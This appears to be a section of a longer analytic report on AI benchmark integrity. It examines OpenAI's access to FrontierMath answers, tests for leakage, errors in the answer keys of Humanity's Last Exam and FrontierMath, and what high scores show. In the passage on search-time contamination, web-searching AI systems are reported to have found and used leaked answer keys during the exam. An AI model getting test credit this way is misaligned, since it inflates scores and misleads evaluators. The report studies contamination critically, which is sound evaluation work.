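The public answers are still a reason for caution about future scores. A model that had memorised them would also reproduce the wrong answers in the key, and could score well above a model that solved every question correctly. No score recorded so far seems to fit that pattern.

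Evaluators had already begun to move on from Humanity's Last Exam. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed it among legacy tests, and the company's main index used a version called HLE-Diamond. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists the charts from OpenAI's November launch of GPT-6.2, and they include neither the exam nor FrontierMath.

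## Who paid, who saw the answers, and whether it raised the scores

OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, can see most of its problems and answers, and has set many of the benchmark's records with its own models. When the arrangement became widely known in January 2025, critics suspected that this access explained OpenAI's scores. Later results partly test that suspicion.

### How the funding became public

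The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. For the full version, Epoch AI approached several possible funders and settled on OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI can test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it can't show the questions or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

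Epoch AI also needed permission to say publicly that OpenAI was involved. It asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI didn't agree until the following month, ahead of announcing its o3 model.

The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Many never heard this, although they had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), director Jaime Sevilla admits that the institute disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked.

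On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a benchmark on which no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch AI added a sentence to its paper the same day thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The sentence didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had the answers.

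In January 2025, an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and wrote that the institute should have pushed harder for openness, particularly towards the people writing the problems. Epoch AI published the terms of the contract later that month.

In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims about AGI. Marcus thought OpenAI had staged the o3 presentation to seem closer to AGI than it was. He wanted the company to disclose whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly, and what advantage the deal had given it.

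The contributors had a grievance whether or not the access raised any scores, because some might have refused to write problems for an AI developer or asked for more money.

### What OpenAI could see

When it reported on GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, Epoch AI listed exactly what OpenAI had:

| Part of the benchmark | Private problems | Questions OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
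| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

OpenAI has the questions but not the solutions for 53 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI keeps both the questions and the solutions for 20 Tier 4 problems to itself.

The economist Paul Romer argues in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that withholding only the solutions is useless. If Epoch AI can find mathematicians to solve a problem, he says, OpenAI can pay others to do the same, or pay the original authors for their answers. The cost would be no obstacle, since solutions to all 53 problems would come to about $400,000 at the $7,500 per problem that Tier 4 contributors earned.

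Romer also rejects the idea that the risk of exposure would keep OpenAI honest. A scientist who lies about a result loses their career, but a company in a winner-take-all market may only need people to believe a false claim until it gets ahead. By the time the truth comes out, customers may have no competitor to switch to.

He was replying to Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer, who believed that the o3 score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about internal results. Glazer added that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model itself. A practical argument for Glazer's view is that a developer who trains on its own test can no longer use it to find out how good its models are.

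OpenAI had also promised, but only verbally, not to train models on the material. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, went further, saying publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept its promise or whether McAleese's statement is true.

A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it. It can run many versions of a model on the problems and keep the version with the best score. Some of that version's lead will be luck, and GPT-5's repeated runs allow a rough estimate of how much. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of solving it in two tries exceeds its chance in one by

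$$\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]-p=p(1-p),$$

which is also the variance of a single try. Epoch AI found that a second try added 5.4 points on average. On a set of 180 problems, luck therefore moves a single run's score by about $\sqrt{0.054/180}$, or 1.7 points. The best of 20 equally good versions would score about three points above their true level.

That is too little to raise the score from 2% to 25%. But a developer that tests often can learn which training methods improve this kind of mathematics. Its models would then really be better, including on problems the developer had never seen. Rivals could still fairly complain that they could not run the same experiments.

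### The lower score for o3

Romer predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently. But Epoch AI tested the model after its public release and published the results on 18 April 2025 (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). The released o3 scored about 10%, well under half the score OpenAI had announced in December.

Epoch AI suggested three possible reasons. OpenAI might have used a better harness, used more computation, or run the model on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later set of 290.

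The change in problems can explain only part of the 15-point gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. The later set seems likely to contain all 180 of the earlier problems. If it does, the released o3 solved at most 29 of those, or 16%, so at least nine of the 15 points must have another cause.

OpenAI had changed o3 before releasing it to the public. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own abstract puzzles, as calling the public o3 "a different model" tuned for chat and products. The foundation also said that every released version used less computation than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use.

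The released o3 also did much worse than the December version on the foundation's puzzles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI didn't own that test, so the similar drop suggests that the December system was stronger or more expensive to run. That difference could explain the lower FrontierMath score without any leaked answers.

They aren't ruled out either. Epoch AI never published a test of the December version, so OpenAI's own report is still the only source for the 25.2%. No whole number of correct answers out of 180 gives 25.2%, so the figure was probably an average over several runs or came from a different number of problems.

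### Comparing visible and held-out problems

If access to the answers raised OpenAI's scores, its models should do better on the problems whose solutions it has than on the rest. Epoch AI has published figures for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Problems | Solved, OpenAI has the solution | Solved, held out | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
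| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1 to 3 | about 123 of 237 (52%) | about 22 of 53 (42%) | about 0.2 |

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce a gap like these. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. If one scattered those 18 successes at random over the 48 problems, the chance that exactly seven would land among the 28 visible ones is

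$$\frac{\binom{28}{7}\binom{20}{11}}{\binom{48}{18}}\approx0.027.$$

Luck alone would produce a split at least this unlikely about 7% of the time, which is slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

All three models did worse on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see, which is the opposite of what we would expect if leakage had raised their scores. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the difference is statistically significant by the usual standard. The three results aren't separate pieces of evidence, though, because related models took the same 48 problems.

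In Tiers 1 to 3, the gap is in the direction that a leak would produce. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Pro could fairly solve a share $a$ of the problems and had also memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the visible ones. Its score on the visible problems would be

$$v=c+(1-c)\,a.$$

With $v=0.52$ and $a=0.42$, the memorised share would be about 17%. But the ten-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so it is consistent with anything from no leak to a large one.

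Across the two comparisons combined, with more weight on the larger one, GPT-5.4 Pro scored about two points higher on the visible problems, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Epoch AI notes that neither individual gap is statistically significant.

All of this assumes that the visible and held-out problems are equally hard, and the Tier 4 results give some reason to doubt it. Knowing the answers shouldn't lower a model's score, so either the lower score on the visible problems was due to chance or the held-out problems were easier. If they were easier, the difference in difficulty could hide a leak. For example, a model without access to the answers might have solved 15% of the visible problems and 55% of the held-out ones. Ten points of GPT-5.4 Pro's 25% on the visible problems would then come from leaked answers, even though the raw comparison seems to rule that out.

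Faulty problems could have the same effect. Epoch AI later corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If 14 of these 19 were among the visible problems, and no model could get credit for a faulty one, then GPT-5.4 Pro solved seven of the 14 sound visible problems and 11 of the 15 sound held-out ones, which would shrink the gap from 30 points to 23.

A better test would use a rival's model as a control. Anthropic and Google can't see any of the private problems, so a gap in their models' scores would reflect differences between the two groups of problems. Subtracting that gap from OpenAI's would leave an estimate of what access was worth:

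$$\text{effect of access}\approx(v_{\text{OpenAI}}-h_{\text{OpenAI}})-(v_{\text{rival}}-h_{\text{rival}}).$$

Here $v$ and $h$ are the scores on the visible and held-out problems. Even this comparison would miss any general improvement from using FrontierMath to choose training methods, because that would raise both of OpenAI's scores. A modest leak could also go undetected, since a gap of 30 points on Tier 4 isn't statistically significant and a gap of five or ten points is even less likely to be.

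Held-out questions don't stay completely secret once a company's own model answers them. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the questions, but not the solutions, passed through OpenAI's servers. It took more care with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, which it ran on an outside host for data security.

Later scores are stronger evidence that a model can do well without the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41 problems in the corrected Tier 4, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 40. Even if all seven of the removed problems had been held out, 13 held-out problems would remain, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of them because it missed only one problem overall. This assumes that OpenAI hadn't gained access to more problems by then. Epoch AI's *Funders* reports that OpenAI paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026 but gives no details of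 access.

Astra also led in mathematics outside the benchmark that OpenAI commissioned, on problems that had no known answers. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra solved two of 68 open problems, while four other models, two of them from Anthropic, solved none. In further attempts, Astra solved one of the two problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four, so the original solutions were unlikely to be lucky hits.

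On this evidence, access to the answers probably had little to do with OpenAI's high scores in 2026. We can infer much less from the comparison about o3 in December 2024, because no held-out result exists for it. Held-out problems were useful here for detecting leaks, even though Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private tests saturate more slowly than public ones.

The 14 problems that only ChatGPT Agent had solved by October 2025 need separate caution because the agent differed from the other systems in both its tools and who ran it. OpenAI conducted the agent's 16 runs, and Epoch AI only graded the answers.

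### A public answer key and a commercial sponsor

Every developer can see the public answers to Humanity's Last Exam and could train on them, on purpose or by accident.

Scale AI, which paid for the prizes, also does business with the companies whose models are tested on the exam. It sells training data that people write or check, mainly to AI developers. In June 2025, Meta bought a stake of about 49% in Scale AI for roughly $14.3 billion. Alexandr Wang, Scale AI's chief executive and one of the exam's authors, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI. Scale AI still publishes a table of results that includes Meta's competitors.

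Scale AI has conflicting interests in the scores. It sells expert-written data, so it benefits when models look weak on expert questions and developers have a reason to buy more. But its customers want their own models to look strong. No known incident suggests that either interest affected a score, and anyone who doubts a result on the public questions can rerun the test. It would be easier to favour a customer on the private questions, but the organisers haven't published any scores on those.

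Web search creates a more direct problem. The organisers removed questions that a model could easily look up, but they also put the answers to the remaining questions online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), a paper from Scale AI, examined the records of AI systems that searched the web while taking Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. For about 3% of the questions, the systems found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The reasoning in some records mentions finding the answer there.

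When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%, which lowers the score on a whole exam by less than half a point. The copies could have added at most about three points, even if the systems would otherwise have gotten every affected question wrong. However, newer systems are better at searching, and the study found signs that Hugging Face wasn't the only source of leaked answers.

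Claude Fable 5.1 gained roughly six points from tools on this exam. The gain may come partly from copied answers, partly from legitimate research and partly from running code. To separate these, an evaluator would have to read the search records or block every page that contains the questions.

FrontierMath has less of this problem. When Epoch AI lets a model search the web, the model can find relevant papers but shouldn't find the official answers.

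Turning off search doesn't help if the answers were in the training data. Comparing a model's scores on the exam's 500 private questions and 2,500 public ones could reveal such memorisation. For a model that scores near 50%, the comparison could detect a gap of about five points. The organisers would need to choose private questions as hard as the public ones, or they would face the same problem as with Tier 4.

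### Which disclosure rules changed

In its January 2025 clarification, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors in future about industry funding and data access before they took part. In June, Sevilla conceded that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results. He promised that Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks, name their funders at release and give all AI companies equal access, either by publishing the problems or by charging a fee.

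That promise came too late to apply to Tier 4, because OpenAI had already commissioned it. When Epoch AI released Tier 4 the following month, OpenAI again had exclusive access to more than half of the private problems.

Epoch AI now discloses more about individual results. Its reports on GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro compare scores on visible and held-out problems. It also discloses that xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4, and says it signed no nondisclosure agreement and publishes results whatever they are.

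Epoch AI's benchmark page also records corrections. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had wrongly rejected answers to one Tier 4 problem. The page explains the change and names the five models that gained from it. All five were OpenAI's, which might have looked suspicious if outsiders had discovered it later.

The list of funders includes three OpenAI contracts: one to develop FrontierMath, one for the 2026 data audit and one for work on a separate set of unsolved problems. Google DeepMind paid Epoch AI to evaluate its AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath. The foundation Coefficient Giving is a far larger known source of money, having granted nearly $48 million since 2022. The list gives amounts for most donations but none for the company contracts, so readers still can't tell how much OpenAI paid.

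OpenAI paid for the audit of a test on which its own models were scored, the kind of arrangement disclosure is meant to expose. Correcting faulty problems was still worthwhile, and Anthropic's model took the lead after Epoch AI released the corrected set.

The newer benchmarks have different access rules. On the FrontierMath: Open Problems page, Epoch AI offers developers paid access to the programs that check solutions and commits not to give any developer exclusive access. For the Erdős benchmark, it publishes the problems and all the code. Because solutions will eventually enter training data, it plans to drop problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

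None of these rules apply to the scores that companies publish themselves. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra from 3 and 4 September. In one comparison, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. The score for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back to 83%. Each figure corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 41, so these are almost certainly Tier 4 scores.

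Astra's score on another test, ARC-AGI-3, had also risen, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the published version. OpenAI said it always verifies results before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. But the Tier 4 changes came after publication. Anthropic's model was first ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, then behind it, then level.

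## How many questions were wrong, and what that did to scores

Auditors of Humanity's Last Exam have disputed between 15% and about 30% of the official answers they checked, and in June 2026 Epoch AI reported errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Errors this common greatly lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly, so scores can level off near 50% even when models have solved most of the sound questions.

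### Why hard questions attract errors

Questions about a hummingbird's tendons or a new result in algebraic geometry are harder to check than school arithmetic, because very few people have the expertise and checking may take them as long as solving the problem. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam later gave reviewers more than the original five minutes, but Phan and colleagues still found cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the answer and the others had missed it.

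FrontierMath shows how much careful reviewers can miss. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. Seven months later, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them.

The second cause is filtering. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, and a model seems to get a question wrong whenever the official answer is wrong. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of them (5%) have a wrong official answer, and the models used as a filter can solve 80% of the questions. The models solve 760 of the 950 sound questions, so the organisers reject those and keep 190. The models also solve 40 of the 50 faulty questions, but their answers don't match the official ones, so all 50 stay in. The finished test has 240 questions, and 21% of them have a wrong official answer.

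More generally, if a share $e$ of the drafts is faulty and the filter removes a share $s$ of the sound ones, the faulty share of the finished test is

$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-s)}.$$

In the example, 40 of the 50 faulty questions aren't hard. An easy question with a mistake in its answer key looks the same as a question at the frontier of knowledge.

About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the real filter, so it was about as strict as the one in the example. If every faulty attempt passed, an error rate of just under 3% among all attempts would have been enough to produce the 15.4% that the organisers later estimated for the public exam. This is only an illustration, because human reviewers removed some faulty questions after the filter, and the filter itself removes a faulty question when a model gives the same wrong answer as the contributor. But it shows that contributors could have been very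 careful and still have produced an exam with many errors.

Faulty questions also make up a larger share of the questions models fail as the models improve. If ten of a test's 100 questions are faulty and a model fails all ten, a model that solves half of the sound questions fails 55 in total, of which 18% are faulty. One that solves 95% of the sound questions fails 14 or 15, of which about 70% are faulty. OpenAI found a similar concentration in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, where at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions.

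### The dispute over chemistry and biology

In July 2025, the research lab FutureHouse published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the lab checked the official answers using independent specialists and Crow, its AI agent for searching scientific papers. They found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the high error rate to the rule that models had to fail each question.

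The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that published research contradicts about 29% of those answers. With 321 questions, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 34%. The interval doesn't account for possible mistakes by Crow or the specialists, or for cases where a published paper may be wrong and the exam right.

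The organisers replied with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. Several experts looked at each question, and its author could answer their objections. Phan and colleagues report disagreement with about 18% of the answers under this procedure. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. Since 25% is inside the interval around 29%, the two sides seem to agree fairly well on how often a specialist will object, but not on whether one objection is enough to call an answer wrong.

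The organisers defend some of the disputed answers by saying that they come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up. Those answers may be true, but the questions can still be bad. If the published evidence points the other way, a model that has read all of it will answer incorrectly, and so will most specialists. The organisers also argue that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, so reviewers shouldn't reject them for lacking a perfect answer. This defence is more convincing, as long as the wording makes that task clear.

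For the whole exam, the organisers audited two samples of 300 questions. They used the first to find warning signs, such as open-ended wording, answers that depended on rounding, and contributors whose questions reviewers had often rejected. They then removed or rewrote questions with similar problems and drew the second sample, which gave the 15.4% figure. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four points either way. If every disputed answer is wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score between 80% and 89%.

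### A check of all 2,500 questions

In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues published *HLE-Verified*, a check of the full exam. They work at Alibaba, many of them on its Qwen models, and they tested two Qwen models on their revised exam.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged whether each question was well posed and whether its answer and worked solution were correct. Several AI models also tried each question eight times. In-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams of specialists proposed repairs to the questions that looked fixable, AI models suggested more, and in-house experts chose the final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 uncertain.

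Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. Questions whose wording or answer changed probably make up about 26% of the text-only exam. This is a rough estimate from the published results, which cover seven models. For five of them, the gain on the whole text-only exam is 26% of the gain on those questions.

The table shows each model's accuracy before and after the revision. The last column is calculated from the other figures, using the 26% estimate.

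| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Faulty questions, original | Faulty questions, repaired | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | about 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | about 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | about 36% |
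| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | about 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | about 33% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | about 24% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions. DeepSeek's overall gain is slightly larger, at 11.5 points in the table and 10.8 in the text. The table also lists identical original scores for Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 on both sets of questions, which could be a copying error. The Qwen model's gain is in line with the others, so there is no sign that the revision favoured Alibaba, its developer.

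The errors lowered every model's score but barely changed the ranking and did not put the wrong model first, so the original exam was still useful for comparing models.

Every model did at least as well on the repaired questions as on the rest, and the weaker models did far better on the repaired ones. Grok got 43% of the repaired questions right and about 24% of the others. Filtering would produce this pattern, since many faulty questions would have passed the filter because their answer keys were wrong, not because they were hard.

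A less flattering explanation is that models helped with the repairs. If the team tended to adopt answers that several models agreed on, every model would score well on the repaired questions, even if the new answers were wrong. Zhai and colleagues say that experts made the final decisions and that agreement among models doesn't prove an answer correct. But one prompt in the paper's appendix assigns a model the role of "final adjudicator" between proposed repairs. To settle this, specialists who hadn't seen any model's answer would have to recheck a sample of the repairs.

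Some of the corrections are beyond dispute. One official geometry formula gave the wrong value in small cases that someone with the right training could check by counting. Other corrections depend on how one reads the question. One question concerned speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a faster model draft text that the main model then accepts or rejects. It asked how often drafts would be accepted if the same model were used for both roles. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because hardware rounding differences make the two copies' results differ slightly. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is correct for the algorithm in theory, but an engineer who ran the test might well measure a rate below 100%.

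The 689 uncertain questions reflect the shortage of people who can check the answers. The team tried to repair questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought specialists could reliably settle an answer. In engineering and the humanities, it labelled most of the questions that had failed the first stage as uncertain and could show almost none to be wrong.

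The errors also distorted the exam's measure of overconfidence. On the faulty questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% after the repairs, because the exam had marked some of its confident, correct answers wrong. Across the whole text-only exam, the error fell less, from 45% to 36%, so the model was still clearly overconfident.

These results also give a second estimate of the exam's ceiling. Some repairs left the official answer unchanged, so a perfect solver would still have earned some points on the faulty questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20% on those questions with the original key and 50% after the repairs, which suggests that about two in five correct answers matched the original key. DeepSeek's scores suggest about one in six. At those rates, a perfect solver would have scored between 78% and 84% on the original exam. That is fairly close to the organisers' estimate,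 despite the much larger number of revisions. This estimate assumes that the uncertain questions are all sound, so the true ceiling could be lower.

### The correction of FrontierMath

Epoch AI found its first faults in Tier 4 while scoring GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. One private question was worded incorrectly, and Epoch AI's grader had made an error on another. Epoch AI fixed the wording and gave the problem again to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both problems, which raised its score by about four points.

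Epoch AI also found a misprint in one of the public sample problems. Several models had lost the point for answering 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the problem as printed but not for the one its author had meant.

The full review came that spring, and in June Epoch AI released the corrected version, with these changes:

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
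| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All tiers | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The final share is higher than the one-third that Epoch AI had flagged in May. Human reviewers may have found further errors, or the later count may include errors that weren't fatal. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, describes the errors as small but critical.

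A likely explanation for most of these errors is that FrontierMath answers are hard to check. An answer is often a single long number at the end of a long argument, and one slip anywhere in the argument can change it. Filtering is unlikely to explain most of the errors. Tier 4's contributors earned money for problems that o4-mini couldn't solve, so a wrong answer made payment more likely. But mathematicians wrote most of the first three tiers before o4-mini existed, and those tiers have a slightly higher error rate.

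### The same models before and after

According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts, the correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. Some gains were very large. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reportedly scored 39.6% on the old Tier 4 and 78% on the corrected one, which is consistent with solving 19 of 48 private problems and then 32 of 41.

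Corrections can explain most of that rise, but not all of it. Epoch AI removed seven private problems and corrected at most 12 of the remaining 41. If all 19 of the model's earlier correct answers were on problems that Epoch AI left unchanged, and the model then solved every corrected problem, it would have 31 correct answers, one fewer than the reported 32. If it had solved any of the removed problems before, or failed any of the corrected ones now, more of the rise would need another explanation.

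The table includes two other models for comparison. It assumes that all 12 corrections were to private problems, which leaves 29 that Epoch AI didn't change. The last column shows what each model would have scored on the new set if the errors had kept it from getting any of the flawed problems right, and if the corrected problems were exactly as hard for it as the unchanged ones.

| Model | Old Tier 4 | Corrected Tier 4 | Expected from the corrections alone |
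|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% to 15% | 19.5% | 21% to 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 35% | about 72.5% | about 59% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | 78% | about 66% |

GPT-5 Pro's score is given as a range because the model solved six problems in October 2025 and probably seven after Epoch AI fixed its grader in January. Its score on the corrected set is about what one would expect from the corrections. The scores for GPT-5.5 come from Digital Applied. A score of 72.5% would be 29 of 40 problems, which is consistent with a run that left one problem unscored.

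The two newer models rose by 12 to 14 points more than the corrections predict. They may have done better on the corrected problems than on the rest, as models did with the repaired questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The test conditions may also have differed between runs. Epoch AI lists the same prompt, Python tool and token limit for both versions of the test, but it ran some earlier Pro models by hand on the ChatGPT website, with different settings. It also scored the Pro models on the corrected set later than the first batch, and OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime. Luck can easily change the score of a single run by a problem or two.

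So the errors probably account for about two thirds of GPT-5.5 Pro's 38-point rise, and perhaps for nearly all of it.

### How much of the difficulty was error

FrontierMath was much closer to saturation in early 2026 than it looked. In March, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on the first three tiers. If only the third of problems flagged in May had fatal errors, the highest possible score was about 67%, and the model had reached three quarters of it. If every error found by June blocked the correct answer, the highest possible score was 57%, and the model had reached almost nine tenths of it. If the errors had not been corrected, scores would have levelled off around there, and observers could easily have mistaken this for a limit of the models' ability.

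Epoch AI may have made a mistake of this kind in October 2025, when it judged about 20% of the problems to be out of reach. Across all its runs, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in the first three tiers. The later review left only 162 to 172 of the 290 unchanged. If the errors in all the others had blocked correct answers, models would already have solved nearly every sound problem at least once. But some errors were probably harmless, and models had probably solved some of the problems that Epoch AI later corrected, so they had probably solved a smaller share of the sound problems. Epoch AI could settle the question by publishing how many of the corrected problems models had solved before June.

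Errors explain less of why Humanity's Last Exam has lasted. The original scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the two strongest models in the Alibaba study, were about 83% or 84% of their revised scores. If the same ratio holds for Claude Opus 5.5, its September 2026 score of 61.4% would be about 73% on a corrected exam. Scores have recently risen by just under two points a month, so those 12 points equal about half a year of progress. The model would still miss about a quarter of the questions, although some of those are probably ones that nobody has been able to verify.

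A score of 90% on the original exam would be above both estimates of its ceiling, and would therefore point to memorised answers.

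## What a high score shows about general ability

Correcting the answer key makes a score more accurate, but even an accurate score may be poor evidence of what a model can do outside the test. Researchers use the term "validity" for how well a score supports the conclusions people draw from it.

Riemer and Peter (2026) argue in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* that exams designed for people lose their validity when machines take them. Their example is the bar exam. A person who does well on it will probably be a competent lawyer, because the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. A language model that does well has produced correct-looking answers to legal questions, but it may still be unable to counsel a nervous client or use judgement in an ambiguous case.

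Bayes' rule makes the argument more precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{able}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unable}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{able})}{P(\text{unable})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{able})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unable})}$$

Suppose half the people who take a law exam can do the job it tests for, and that 90% of those people pass, along with 15% of the others. A pass then raises the probability that a candidate can do the job from 50% to 86%. A model that has read vast amounts of legal text might have an 80% chance of passing even if it couldn't do the job. With the other figures unchanged, a pass would raise the probability only from 50% to 53%. The 80% is invented, and the only way to find the real figure is to see how well models that pass do legal work.

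Riemer and Peter give two more reasons for doubt. The first is that developers optimise their models for leaderboards, so a rising score on Humanity's Last Exam shows only that models have become better at the kinds of questions it contains. The second is that machine intelligence is fundamentally different from ours. People learn continuously, have needs and goals, and use language to communicate, whereas a language model has "nothing underneath" the language. The second reason matters little for AGI, since a machine without needs or goals could still do most intellectual work. The first is more useful because it leads to a prediction that later events can test.

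Exams also leave out much of what experts do. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist whom Riemer and Peter quote, thinks no static test can capture people's ability to "tackle previously unimaginable questions". "Humanity's Last Exam" acknowledges that its benchmark doesn't test open-ended research, in which people choose their own problems and may have to abandon an approach after a month. An average score also doesn't show whether a model gets the same simple task right every time.

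### New mathematics

The models that did best on FrontierMath produced new mathematical results soon after their high scores, which suggests that the scores reflected more than skill at taking tests.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it also published two results about the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that number to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. The second result improved a bound on unusually large gaps, changing a term that had stood for more than 80 years. These results are especially relevant because the same model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, but it is unclear how much people contributed to them.

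Five days later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed to prove that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question had been open for about 90 years and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million award from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the proof constructs a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite.

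The written proof is 166 pages long. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, so a computer can check every step. If the check succeeds, people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. That requires reading the theorem and its definitions carefully, but not following the whole proof.

A successful check of the code doesn't show that the written paper is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that an inequality in the written paper's Lemma 8.6 is stronger than its counterpart in the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, still thinks the code contains a real solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

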